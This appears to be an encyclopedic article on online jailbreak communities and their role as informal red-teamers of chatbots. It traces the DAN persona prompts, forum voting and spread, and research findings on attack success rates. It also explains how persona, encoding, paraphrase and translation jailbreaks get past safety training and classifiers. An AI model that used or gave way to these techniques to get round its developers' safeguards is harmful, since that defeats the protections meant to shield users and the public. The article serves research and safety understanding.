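# Online jailbreak communities as informal red-teamers of deployed chatbots

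## What a jailbreak is and who looks for them

Online jailbreak communities are groups of people, mostly hobbyists, who look for ways to make AI chatbots answer requests that the developers trained them to refuse, and who share what they find. They meet on Reddit, on the chat platform Discord, on X (formerly Twitter) and on websites that collect prompts, the texts a user types into a chatbot. The activity grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025), a study of some of the earliest participants, describes large numbers of screenshots on Twitter and Reddit, and public demonstrations of failure within hours of each big company's release.

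Developers also read the posts. Few companies at the time had dedicated staff for red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone harmful does, and people inside and outside the companies came to use the collections of a few prolific posters as a reference. This is the argument for treating the hobbyists as an informal, unpaid safety team, though the first objection is that everyone else can read the posts too.

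### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text which words tend to follow which. This first stage of training gives the model its fluency and most of its knowledge, including some that nobody would want it to share, but doesn't teach it to refuse requests consistently. Developers add that later, in safety training, often by a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare several answers to the same request and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they preferred. If the raters prefer a polite refusal over bomb-making instructions, the model becomes more likely to refuse, and it may also refuse similar requests that no rater saw.

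*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early study of jailbreaks written by ordinary users, tested six models on forbidden questions in 13 categories, including malware and hate speech. When the questions were asked without a jailbreak, models trained with RLHF resisted them, but Dolly, an openly released model, had an average attack success rate (the share of attempts counted as successful) of 0.857.

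A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks the user's request or the model's answer and blocks what it classifies as harmful. A jailbreak has to get past every safeguard the developer has put in place, so a prompt that gets the model to produce a harmful answer can still fail because a classifier blocks that answer.

Users find it hard to tell the layers apart. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a survey from June and July 2024 of 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week. Of those who answered the question, 42% had had a chatbot refuse a request. The company's policy had appeared on screen for 199 people, 159 noticed that the chatbot was deliberately leaving something out, and 47 got an error message.

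### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and where the words come from

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to produce output its safeguards are meant to block, regardless of the user's motive or how serious the output is. The definition therefore includes the case of one respondent to Grosse and Ebert, who pushed past a refusal to get a gory scene for a book they were writing.

A narrow jailbreak gets a chatbot to answer one or a few requests it would otherwise refuse. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of such requests, and is typically a block of text to which the user adds a question. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a paper on detecting jailbreaks, uses the term this way for the prompts on JailbreakChat, a website that collected them. Universal jailbreaks can do more harm because once one person has found a prompt that works, thousands of others can paste it without having the skill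 to find it themselves. Some researchers also call a technique universal when it works on many models. This is a separate property, and a prompt may have either one without the other.

Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. In a jailbreak, the user is trying to get around the developer's rules. In the kind of prompt injection that most worries security people, the hostile text is in something the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the user may be the victim. For example, an employee might ask a chatbot with access to her inbox to summarise a PDF from outside the company. If someone has hidden instructions in the PDF, the model may follow them, because it receives instructions and material as a single stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In the British survey, 12% of the people who used chatbots at work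 both gave them content they had not written and gave them access to other programs, the two things such an attack needs.

The programmer Simon Willison, who popularised the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, has argued for distinguishing it from jailbreaking, but others do not always do so. Shen and colleagues list prompt injection among the strategies used in forum jailbreaks, and four of the 28 people Inie and colleagues interviewed used the term for the whole activity.

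The word "jailbreak" comes from phones. Early iPhone users "jailbroke" their handsets to escape Apple's restrictions, whether to install pirated software or just to change the background image. (The word may go back further, to Unix systems, where administrators can confine a program to a "jail", a walled-off part of the file system.) "Red teaming" comes from military war games, in which a red team plays the enemy and a blue team defends. The term passed into computer security and then into machine learning. In the original senses, a jailbreaker is a customer who wants to remove the vendor's limits, while a red teamer attacks to help the defenders. It is debatable which word suits the online communities, and calling them red teamers partly assumes that they work for the defenders' benefit.

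### Where they gather

Shen and colleagues made the best early count. They collected 15,140 prompts dating from December 2022 to December 2023 and classed 1,405 as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' own tags. All but two of the jailbreaks came from the sources in this table.

| Source | How people get in | Accounts, 2023 | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/ChatGPT (Reddit) | open | 2.3 million | 176 |
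| r/ChatGPTPromptGenius (Reddit) | open | 97,500 | 24 |
| r/ChatGPTJailbreak (Reddit) | open | 13,500 | 225 |
| Six Discord servers | invitation link | no figure | 469 |
| FlowGPT (prompt-sharing site) | open | no figure | 405 |
| JailbreakChat (voting site) | open | no figure | 79 |
| AIPRM (browser extension) | open, after installation | about 1 million | 25 |

A jailbreak forum's membership is a poor guide to how many people contribute jailbreaks. r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which Reddit later banned, drew 12,800 members in six months, enough to put it in the top 5% of Reddit forums by size, but the researchers could extract jailbreaks from only 183 accounts there. Their method depended on a standard posting format, so 183 is probably an undercount, but even several times as many would be a small share of the members. Across all the sources, 803 accounts had posted a jailbreak, and 632 of them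 had done so only once.

The places where people shared jailbreaks also changed quickly. Up to August 2023, at least 62% of new jailbreak prompts came from Reddit and Discord. From September onwards, more than 75% came from websites, most notably FlowGPT. JailbreakChat, where users voted prompts up or down, stayed online from early 2023 into 2024, though Shen and colleagues saw no updates after May 2023. Any estimate of the community's size therefore needs a date and a platform.

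Jailbreak communities also vary in how open they are. Discord servers admit people through invitation links, but a public directory lists many of them, which is how Shen and colleagues found their six. These servers are semi-public at most, and some of their users asked others to keep prompts off public sites. Other groups are closed. Inie and colleagues heard of an invitation-only space on Slack, a workplace chat service, that admitted only professional red teamers, and of small group chats among Twitter regulars. Nobody can count what circulates in these closed groups, so every published figure covers only the visible part.

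The open part of these communities was playful, at least early on. In *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, Metz (2023) reported for Bloomberg that some users treated the restrictions much like a video game.

The scene's best-known figure goes by the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator. The technology news site VentureBeat, which interviewed him in 2024, reported that he had been removing the restrictions on leading models, including Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Phi, since 2023. The results ranged from drug-making instructions to images of pop stars taking drugs. In May 2023 he launched a Discord server, BASI PROMPT1NG, and invited other jailbreakers to share their methods there. By late 2025 the server had 40,000 members, according to the notes for an episode of the podcast Latent Space. John V, another jailbreaker, is listed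 there as a co-founder. Both men appeared on the episode with altered voices.

The same notes introduce BT6, a group of 28 led by Pliny, as a "white-hat" collective (hackers with good intentions) devoted to openness. All of this is the group's own account. The figure of 40,000 members needs the same caution as Reddit's. If people posted jailbreaks at the rate Shen and colleagues saw on r/ChatGPTJailbreak, five or six hundred of those members would be contributors, and that is a guess. The podcast's description of the group's outlook, as red teaming by people who refuse to "lobotomize models" in the name of safety, is more revealing. A professional red team ultimately wants the safeguards to hold, but it is less clear that Pliny does.

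### The people behind the early jailbreaks

The closest study of why people do this is by Inie and colleagues, published in PLOS ONE in January 2025. But the researchers held their interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, when the activity did not yet have an agreed name.

The researchers approached the people who posted most about jailbreaking on Twitter, Discord and Slack, and asked each interviewee to suggest others, a method called snowball sampling. They stopped at 28 people because new interviews had largely stopped producing new themes. The IT University of Copenhagen described the group in a press release as a mix of professionals at leading technology companies and people with a general interest. Employers included Microsoft, Google, several universities and a cannabis farm, where one interviewee handled the inventory. Eight held doctorates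 and one had dropped out of community college. Most were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and four agreed to talk.

The conversations took place by video call and were fairly open-ended. The researchers asked people to share their screens and attack a model live while thinking aloud, because concrete examples turned out to be more useful than descriptions. The recordings total 1,603 minutes. The researchers analyzed the transcripts using grounded theory, which involves labeling passages, grouping the labels and building an explanation from the groups. They attached 265 labels to more than 2,000 passages and sorted the labels into 16 categories. This method produces hypotheses but does not test them. Inie and colleagues acknowledge this and mostly don't report how many people held a given view.

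*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), the preprint of the same study, distinguishes motives that come from the activity itself from external ones. Most interviewees attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One described spending an hour or two on something he had never meant to try. Another said of its purpose, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Many also worried about where the technology was going. One wanted the public to see that a model's safeguards fail against a clever opponent, so that nobody would believe OpenAI's chief executive had the matter under control. The external motives were the hope of being hired, attention on social media and, for the few on professional red teams, pay.

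Their goals also varied. Some played games with a fixed target, such as getting the model to suggest crimes. Others wanted material to post. Many were looking for roughly what a company would call risks, namely leaks of private data, bias, toxic language and falsehoods.

The researchers derived five defining traits of what they call LLM red teaming from these conversations. It is non-malicious, and it seeks limits, meaning the attacker tries to get something the model's creators did not want. It is manual, with people writing prompts by hand instead of generating them with software. It is a team effort even when nobody has formally set up a team, since people borrow from one another's posts and take care to give credit. It also requires what the researchers call an alchemist mindset, in which people try combinations without a theory of why they work. One interviewee liked to call prompts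 spells and models demons.

The preprint also contains a taxonomy of 12 strategies and 35 techniques, in five categories.

| Category | Strategies | General idea | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | code and encoding; prompt injection; stylising | change the form in which the request reaches the model | 15 |
| Rhetoric | persuasion and manipulation; Socratic questioning | work on the model as one would work on a person | 5 |
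| Possible worlds | emulation; world-building | describe a setting where other rules hold | 3 |
| Fictionalising | switching genre; re-storying; role-play | borrow a known genre, story or character | 7 |
| Stratagems | scattershot; meta-prompting | exploit randomness, or ask the model itself for ideas | 5 |

The total of 35 counts one technique twice because it appears under two of the language strategies. The two entries that matter most for the history of the forums are persona jailbreaks, which ask the model to play a character not bound by its rules, and encoding jailbreaks, which disguise a request by writing it in another form. The first belong under role-play and the second under language. Inie and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete. By the time of publication, many of the techniques had stopped working on the most popular models. They think this was partly because the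 community was so open that developers could fix the weaknesses it found.

### Is "non-malicious" a finding?

The study describes red teaming as "inherently non-malicious", mostly because of how it defines the term. This is easily misread as a finding that jailbreakers in general are never malicious.

Inie and colleagues define LLM red teaming as making adversarial content and sharing the results "for the benefit of model development and public knowledge", and they add that a practice without open sharing would not count as red teaming. Someone who used a jailbreak to write scam messages and told nobody would therefore not be a red teamer. The researchers accept that people can jailbreak with good or malicious intent, so there is no contradiction, but no evidence about jailbreakers could count against the claim that red teamers share their results for the benefit of others.

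The label was also the researchers' choice. Asked to name the activity, six interviewees said prompt engineering, four said red teaming and two said jailbreaking. The researchers later settled on red teaming, which implies good faith in the military and in computer security, where the red team is on the defenders' side. They also note a consensus that red teaming needs a target goal and cannot be open-ended, yet much of the tinkering they describe was open-ended. So they relaxed the requirement of a target goal but kept the more flattering one of good faith.

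The sampling also made the study less likely to find criminals, because it recruited people who post their jailbreaks publicly and then, through snowball sampling, their acquaintances. The evidence on intent is what participants said about themselves on recorded calls, and the researchers concede that nobody was likely to confess to a crime. One of the interviewees joined the two original researchers to label the transcripts, and the preprint's acknowledgements list Jonathan Stray, the second author, among the participants. Insiders often improve this kind of research because they understand what they are hearing, but they are less well placed to doubt it.

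The timing of the interviews may matter more than any of this. One interviewee estimated that the scene had perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter. The earliest posts that Shen and colleagues collected from r/ChatGPTJailbreak date from February 2023, after the interviews had ended, and Pliny's server opened in May. A study of the founders, however thorough, would not describe a forum with thousands of members or a server with 40,000.

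The 28 participants came from very different jobs and gave similar accounts, they demonstrated their attacks live, and several expressed worry about harm to other people. It is reasonable to believe that the early, public core of the activity consisted largely of curious people who meant no harm. The study is not evidence about the intentions of people who copy their prompts. Shen and colleagues point out that jailbreak prompts increasingly turn up in underground services that sell malicious uses of public models. The Discord users who wanted prompts kept off public sites are harder to classify. They may only have wanted a trick to last longer, which is hardly malice, but strictly they fail the test of open sharing and so would not be red teamers. Even the university was unsure how to present the result, since ITU's press release opens with a question about people who use LLMs "for malicious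 purposes".

Grosse and Ebert's British survey gives some sense of jailbreaking among everyone else, since its sample did not come from the enthusiasts' own circles. In it, 231 respondents said they had deliberately tried to get an answer that the chatbot had refused. That is 28% of those who answered the question and about a quarter of the whole sample. The measure is broad, since it includes people who tried only once or were only correcting a misunderstanding, and Grosse and Ebert themselves wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would be a better description than jailbreaking. Like the interviews, the survey relies on self-report. The motives look different from the hobbyists', however. Entertainment, testing the limits and wanting a specific piece of information were about equally common, each named by 120 to 129 people. The first two match what the interviewees said, but the third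 barely features among the hobbyists' motives. Grosse and Ebert do not report what the 120 people who named it wanted to know.

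## How a forum finds, tests and spreads a jailbreak

A jailbreak that does well on a public forum tends to go through the same steps. Someone posts an attempt, and other users copy and change it. Votes and replies push some versions up the page, and collectors repost them on websites where anyone can copy them. Eventually the developer changes the model so that the prompt stops working, and users write new variants. The best-known example is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a persona jailbreak that ChatGPT users on Reddit developed over the winter of 2022–23.

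### From one post to DAN 5.0

Getahun (2023) reported in *Breaking ChatGPT*, an article for the news site Insider, that users tried to break ChatGPT's rules from the day it came out, and that at first they often only had to ask it to ignore them. The forum r/ChatGPT soon filled with "evil" versions of the chatbot. An electrical engineering student posting as u/walkerspider wanted a more neutral character that would not follow the restrictions, because he thought they were also blocking harmless content. He told Getahun that he tested his prompt for the character for about an hour and a half before posting it in December 2022.

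Accounts of the first DAN post differ slightly. Slashdot, a technology news site, credits walkerspider and quotes an answer in which the DAN character gave the date as 14 December 2022, though a chatbot's answer about the date is weak evidence. *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, an entry in the internet culture encyclopedia Know Your Meme, credits a different user, u/Seabout, with the first guide to making a DAN, posted on r/ChatGPT on 15 December. Both may be right, since the prompt and the guide could have been separate posts. Either way, DAN appeared about two weeks after ChatGPT did.

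Other users then began numbering their own versions. David Blunk wrote DAN 3.0. On 4 February 2023 the user u/SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0, which kept the character and added a threat to end its existence, according to Gorrell in *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt*. By mid-February dozens of Reddit users were building versions. SessionGloomy told Getahun that it was a fun task, partly to see how popular the post would become compared with other DAN makers' posts. Reddit's votes therefore gave users a reason to improve the prompt as well as a way to rank the results.

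The maker of a new version usually chose which outputs to show as evidence that it worked. SessionGloomy's examples included a statement endorsing racist violence, which OpenAI's safeguards were certainly meant to block, and a claim that the Earth looks purple from space, which is merely false. Readers of the thread could not tell how many attempts had failed before these answers appeared, or whether the same prompt would get a useful answer to a dangerous question.

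Shen and colleagues tried to trace this spread from dated posts. The earliest DAN prompt they found was posted on r/ChatGPTPromptGenius on 8 January 2023, and variants appeared on other Reddit forums and Discord about a month later. But DAN had been on r/ChatGPT since December 2022. Their collection from that forum relied on users' tags, and its earliest jailbreak dates from February 2023, so it probably missed the original. The month-long delay is therefore unreliable. They also found that prompts reached websites an average of 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord, though for DAN at least the true gap was probably longer.

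### What the votes measured

In early 2023 Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, built the voting site Jailbreak Chat. Metz reported that Albert gathered prompts from Reddit and other forums and added his own, and that visitors could submit theirs. Prompts went on the site after a brief check, and logged-in users voted on whether they worked. The site ranked prompts by upvotes minus downvotes. On 9 June 2023 the top prompt was "Dev Mode v2", which asks ChatGPT to act as if it had a special developer mode.

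*JailbreaksOverTime* treats a prompt's net vote as a signal of its success over time, because users could change their votes whenever they liked. This is partly reasonable, since hundreds of people pasting a prompt in front of their own questions test it for free on a wider range of requests than its maker would. But few voters are likely to come back and withdraw their vote when a prompt stops working. Visitors also try whatever is at the top and then vote on it, which reinforces the ranking. And nobody recorded what the voters had asked, so a prompt that was good for rude jokes could outrank one that was good for malware.

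Albert's second measure was a "Jailbreak score" from 1 to 100 for how well each prompt worked on GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. He described it in Product Hunt's *Jailbreak Chat*, the page on which he launched the site to a wider public, but did not explain there how he calculated it. Prompts with the same net vote could have different scores. Hugging Face's *ChatGPT Jailbreak Prompts*, apparently a copy of the site's list, has two prompts with a net vote of −5 and scores of 62 and 44, the latter for DAN 7.0. Voters may have been using newer models than the one Albert scored, or they may have wanted only the best prompt on the page and marked down the rest.

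Replies also helped test prompts. Shen and colleagues note that the comments under jailbreak posts were often about whether the prompt worked. This makes sense because most accounts posted a jailbreak only once and had no reputation to go by. Shen and colleagues also found 28 accounts that worked on jailbreaks for more than 100 days, sharing nine prompts each on average. The most prolific account refined and posted 36 prompts across three Discord servers between February and October 2023, and quickly adapted prompts written for GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Much of the variation in the cycle may come from a few accounts like this one.

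### Clusters of copies

Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreaks. Three people checked 200 of these and 200 ordinary prompts by hand, and agreed almost perfectly on which were which. To see how far copying went, the researchers measured how many small edits would turn each jailbreak into each of the others. They linked the pairs that were similar enough and used an algorithm to sort the linked texts into 131 groups. The paper calls these groups "jailbreak communities", but "clusters" is clearer because they consist of prompts, not people.

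About 91% of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. A typical small cluster came from two accounts, appeared in two places and lasted 42 days. Eleven clusters were larger, and on average these came from 24 accounts, appeared in seven places and lasted 208 days. The original DAN prompt and its close copies form the earliest and most widely spread of the eleven. Another, built around developer mode, combined several tricks, and its prompts averaged 934 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with 426 for DAN.

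Two of the large clusters appeared only on FlowGPT rather than travelling from forums to websites, and both were among the latest to emerge. A third started on Discord and took 142 days to reach Reddit and 109 to reach websites. After reading the comments, the researchers concluded that the delay may have been intentional, since the Discord users who wanted prompts kept off public sites said they wanted to avoid detection.

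### Did the popular prompts work better?

Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts spread and attract variants, while ineffective ones soon vanish. Their experiment with forbidden questions provides a way to check this.

The paper "Do Anything Now" tested jailbreak prompts on questions in 13 categories based on OpenAI's usage policy. GPT-4 wrote 30 questions for each category, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. They chose five prompts from each of the eleven large clusters: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two at random. They asked the models every question with every prompt five times, which produced 107,250 samples. A response counted as a success only if it actually answered the question, so a general description of a botnet would not count as instructions for building one. As a control, they also asked the questions without a jailbreak.

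| Model | No jailbreak | Average of 55 prompts | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 0.442 | 0.685 | 0.999 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.528 | 0.555 | 0.910 |
| ChatGLM (ZhipuAI) | 0.597 | 0.681 | 0.973 |
| Dolly (Databricks) | 0.857 | 0.870 | 0.939 |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 0.477 | 0.656 | 0.950 |

Much of the jailbreaks' apparent success came in restricted categories such as legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, where the models mostly answered without them. GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of the lobbying questions with no jailbreak. With one, the rate fell to 89.6%, partly because some of the characters it was playing refused to do anything outside their role. It answered only 5.3% of the questions about illegal activity when asked plainly, but 51.7% with the average jailbreak and all of them with the best. An overall attack success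 rate of 0.685 therefore overstates what the prompts added in some categories and doesn't show how much they added in the worst ones.

The researchers then tested 129 prompts from the smaller clusters on GPT-3.5. Their average success rate was 0.644, only slightly below that of the prompts that had spread widely. However, 15 of the 55 widely spread prompts (27%) had a success rate above 0.95, compared with 16 of the 129 obscure ones (12%). Popularity was therefore some guide to success, but anyone who looked only at popular prompts would have missed about half of the most effective ones. Users kept making prompts longer, but length had no statistically significant relationship with success.

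### The patch and the next variant

Press reports from February 2023 describe OpenAI adjusting the rules as users found ways around them, but Shen and colleagues tested three dated versions of GPT-3.5 and found almost no change until November.

| GPT-3.5 version | No jailbreak | Large clusters, average | Large clusters, best | Small clusters, average | Small clusters, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
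| 1 March 2023 | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
| 13 June 2023 | 0.413 | 0.671 | 0.997 | 0.614 | 1.000 |
| 6 November 2023 | 0.416 | 0.103 | 0.477 | 0.162 | 0.867 |

The tests used versions that OpenAI offered to programmers, and the company may have made quicker fixes to the ChatGPT website. Users can also easily mistake bad luck for a patch, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Someone whose favourite prompt fails twice in a row may well announce that OpenAI has blocked it.

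Five of the prompts had success rates above 0.95 on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of them had been online for more than 240 days. It may not have worked that whole time, but the June figures make it likely that the best prompts kept working on GPT-3.5 for several months while anyone could copy them.

In the November version of GPT-3.5, adding a well-known jailbreak to a forbidden question now made the model much less likely to answer than if the user had simply asked. It also refused harmless questions, such as what one plus one is, when they came with one of these prompts. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the jailbreak prompts. If so, the model had become better at recognising those prompts but no better at refusing forbidden questions, since it still answered them just as often when they were asked without a jailbreak.

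The researchers tried to get past this kind of safeguard by paraphrasing the jailbreaks by machine, translating them into Chinese and back, or introducing spelling mistakes. The best prompt's success rate rose from 0.477 to between 0.517 and 0.857, depending on the method, and it typically took fewer than ten paraphrases to beat the original result. Forum users were already rewording each other's prompts and would have needed no special skill to do the same. Three prompts from the small clusters, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT, still worked more than 80% of the time without rewording. That is a tiny number, but it fits the view of the Discord users who thought that keeping a prompt quiet would make it last.

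Shen and colleagues also tested three external safeguards, all safety classifiers. OpenAI's moderation service reduced the average success rate by 0.091, a model from the company Together by 0.030 and Nvidia's NeMo-Guardrails by 0.019. OpenAI's service reduced the success rate of the most effective prompt by 0.431. The researchers blame the classifiers' weak results on the limits of their training data. They reported their findings to OpenAI, to the makers of ChatGLM, Dolly and Vicuna, and to FlowGPT. By the time they submitted the paper, only LMSYS, which makes Vicuna, had acknowledged the report.

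Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to an arms race. Jailbreak prompts grew longer during 2023 and peaked in length in the months when OpenAI released updates, which would fit with users adding new tricks to get past new defences. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, argue that users got stuck instead. They collected 2.2 million chatbot conversations and compared a sample of about 104,000 on measures such as vocabulary, readability and how far the text could be compressed. Attempted jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, and they did not grow more complex in the one collection with dates that spanned many months. The toxicity of the chatbots' answers fell in June 2023 and mostly stayed down, which Creo and colleagues attribute to model updates.

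This is hard to reconcile with the table above, where nothing happens until November, probably because of how Creo and colleagues defined a successful jailbreak. They counted a conversation as one if software scored both the user's and the chatbot's words as toxic, a measure that finds insults and obscenity but will miss a polite explanation of how to commit fraud. When Shen and colleagues ran a similar toxicity test, only 0.01% of the answers from the DAN cluster were toxic, against more than 22% for a cluster whose prompts demanded swearing. Creo and colleagues' measure would therefore miss nearly every DAN success, recording the conversation as a failed jailbreak if the user's words were toxic and as an ordinary conversation if they were not. The result is reasonable evidence that ChatGPT became less abusive in mid-2023, but much weaker evidence about jailbreaks.

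### Prompts from 2025

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to repeat the exercise on later models. Its software monitored Reddit, Discord, GitHub (where programmers share code), X and specialist security forums from January to May 2025, filtering posts by keyword and then with a language model. After duplicates were removed, 198 prompts remained, of which 43% came from Discord, 31% from Reddit, 18% from GitHub, 8% from the security forums and none from X.

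Gasmi and colleagues describe Discord as the place where jailbreaks start before spreading elsewhere, but their data cannot show this. The study is a snapshot that did not follow any prompt from one platform to another, and the paper's example of such a move is hypothetical. Each platform's share also depends on which sites the software searched, and it did not search prompt-sharing sites such as FlowGPT, which supplied most new jailbreaks at the end of 2023. The dated posts in the earlier study, despite their gaps, are better evidence that jailbreaks tend to start on Reddit or Discord.

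Gasmi and colleagues rewrote each prompt in 71 ways, including encodings, translations and emotional appeals, and tried every version on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2.0% of attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Newer OpenAI models were harder to jailbreak than older ones, while newer Anthropic models were easier. Prompts from Discord succeeded most often, at 2.8%, though the differences between platforms were small.

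Some of the drop from the 68.5% that forum prompts achieved on GPT-3.5 in early 2023 to this 2.0% is surely real, but the two figures measure different things, so jailbreaking did not necessarily become more than thirty times harder. Shen and colleagues mostly used prompts as their makers had written them. The 2025 figure is an average over 71 alterations, many of which may have ruined a prompt that worked, whereas a forum user would keep the one version that succeeded and ignore the rest. A further 44.9% of the answers were neither clear refusals nor clear successes, so the result depends a lot on what counts as a success. In a later analysis of about 22,000 tests, the paper also gives success rates of 11% and 17% for two groups that together cover all the prompts tested, which are hard to reconcile with 2.0% overall.

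### Were hobbyists faster than OpenAI?

Gasmi and colleagues write that users often share ways around safeguards weeks or months before formal security assessments describe them, and their main example is DAN. This is clearly true if the comparison is with published research. Some people also claim that hobbyists found the weaknesses before OpenAI's own testers did, which is harder to establish.

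OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Shen and colleagues trace the sharing of jailbreaks to that same day, citing a blog post called *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*. GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023. By 8 April, less than four weeks later, a visitor to Jailbreak Chat had sent Albert a prompt that could get GPT-4 to give detailed instructions for making a petrol bomb, according to Metz. The visitor may have found the prompt well before then.

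When a jailbreak works on the day of release, the company's testers may have missed it, or they may have found something like it and the company released the model anyway. Reddit posts don't show which happened. Only a dated record of what the testers tried, and what OpenAI did about it, would settle the question for either model. The second explanation has some support. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in 2023 that "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models", which suggests that the company expected users to find flaws and counted this as a benefit of releasing early.

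A new model could weaken existing jailbreaks. One persona prompt from Jailbreak Chat had got the original ChatGPT to explain lockpicking, but it seemed to work only occasionally on GPT-4, which OpenAI said had stronger restrictions. OpenAI had therefore largely blocked at least one known method by the time of release, and users had to look for something new.

It is easier to show that the hobbyists were faster than OpenAI's fixes. The company could read the DAN threads for months, yet in June 2023 GPT-3.5 still answered most of the forbidden questions when they came with a popular jailbreak. It took walkerspider an hour and a half to find a jailbreak, but fixing one without blocking a lot of harmless role-play takes much more work. The November version refused to add one and one, which suggests that OpenAI had not entirely managed it.

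### Search by numbers

A crowd has an advantage even if none of its members is especially good at finding jailbreaks, because it can make many tries. If each of n independent tries has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n, since (1 − p)^n is the chance that every try fails.

Suppose a single try has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a weakness. A team of 50 testers making 100 tries each would have about a 4.9% chance of finding it at least once, so they would probably conclude that it did not exist. If 100,000 forum users, less than 5% of the accounts r/ChatGPT had in 2023, made ten tries each, the chance of at least one success would be 99.995%. On average, ten of their million tries would succeed, and users would post about the weakness on the forum.

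*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that at least one of several tries succeeds. If each try has a 1% chance, the formula gives about 60% for 90 tries and about 98% for 400. It assumes that the tries are independent and the chance per try stays fixed, and neither is true on a forum.

The chance may be zero for some requests. Suppose we don't know whether a weakness exists, and think it equally likely that every try has a 2 in 100,000 chance or that none has any chance. The average is still 1 in 100,000, and five thousand tries have about a 4.8% chance of succeeding, almost the same as before. But a million tries now have only about a 50% chance, and a billion would do no better. The simple formula is most misleading for very large crowds, where people most want to use it.

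Copying reduces the effective number of tries as well. If a thousand people paste DAN into ChatGPT, they are all testing the same prompt, although the randomness in the model's replies gives it a thousand chances to comply. Trying different prompts helps much more. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested 36 settings of one attack method on Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, using 100 harmful requests. The best setting worked on 81 requests and the average setting on about a fifth as many, but every request succeeded under at least one setting. A forum that produced 36 real variants would therefore find more successful attacks than one that copied the top-voted prompt 36 times. Voting may sometimes make the search worse, because it draws everyone towards the same prompt.

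Forum users also build on earlier attempts, and someone who starts from a prompt that nearly works has far better odds than someone typing at random. DAN is an example, since walkerspider had been reading other people's attempts before he started. If he made one try a minute, he made about 90. The chance that at least one would work was less than 0.1% if each try had odds of 1 in 100,000, and about 60% if each had odds of 1 in 100. The second figure is probably closer to the truth, because of that reading and because the model of December 2022 was easy to fool. The odds would be different against a harder model, or after a patch halfway through the search.

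False reports increase with the number of tries. If one try in 100,000 works, and people wrongly report a success after one failed try in 1,000, a million tries produce about 1,000 false reports and ten real ones. Forum members then have to tell them apart through replies and votes.

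## Why role-play, personas and encodings got past safety training

Forum users could improve a jailbreak by trial and error without knowing why it worked. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argue in *Jailbroken* that safety training fails in two ways, an explanation that later researchers took up. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt makes refusing conflict with something else the developer trained the model to do. The second is mismatched generalization, where a request comes in a form that the model can process but that its safety training never covered. Persona jailbreaks mostly rely on competing objectives, and encoding jailbreaks on mismatched generalization.

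### Two ways a refusal can fail

A persona jailbreak makes a chatbot's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to withhold certain content. Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot to follow harmless instructions but never to give away the ending of a certain detective novel. A user asks it to play a party guest who has read the book and can't keep a secret. Playing a part is harmless in itself, but here the chatbot must either give away the ending or disobey the user. Which it does depends on how strongly it was trained to follow instructions and to keep the ending secret.

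Wei and colleagues explain DAN's success by two features of the prompt. Its dense instructions on how to play the character drew on the model's training to follow instructions. The prompt also asked the model to label its answers with the character's name. In ordinary text, such a label usually comes before something the character would say, so the model's pretraining favoured an answer over a refusal.

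They trace the conflict to the quantity that training maximises. For InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 builds on, this was roughly:

reward from human ratings − β × (distance from the original model) + γ × (fit to ordinary text)

Here β and γ are weights that the developer chooses. The last two terms keep the model fluent while it is trained to produce responses that raters prefer. They also penalize a refusal when it would be a very unlikely continuation of the text so far, and a jailbreak can be written to make that penalty large. Training a bigger model on the same formula involves the same trade-off, which is why Wei and colleagues doubt that scale alone will solve the problem.

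Mismatched generalization occurs because developers train a model on a vast range of text but teach it to refuse using a much narrower range. If the same chatbot learned its no-spoilers rule only from examples in plain English, a user might get the ending by asking in Morse code. The model learned to read Morse from internet text, but its refusal training included nothing like it. A rarer language could have the same effect.

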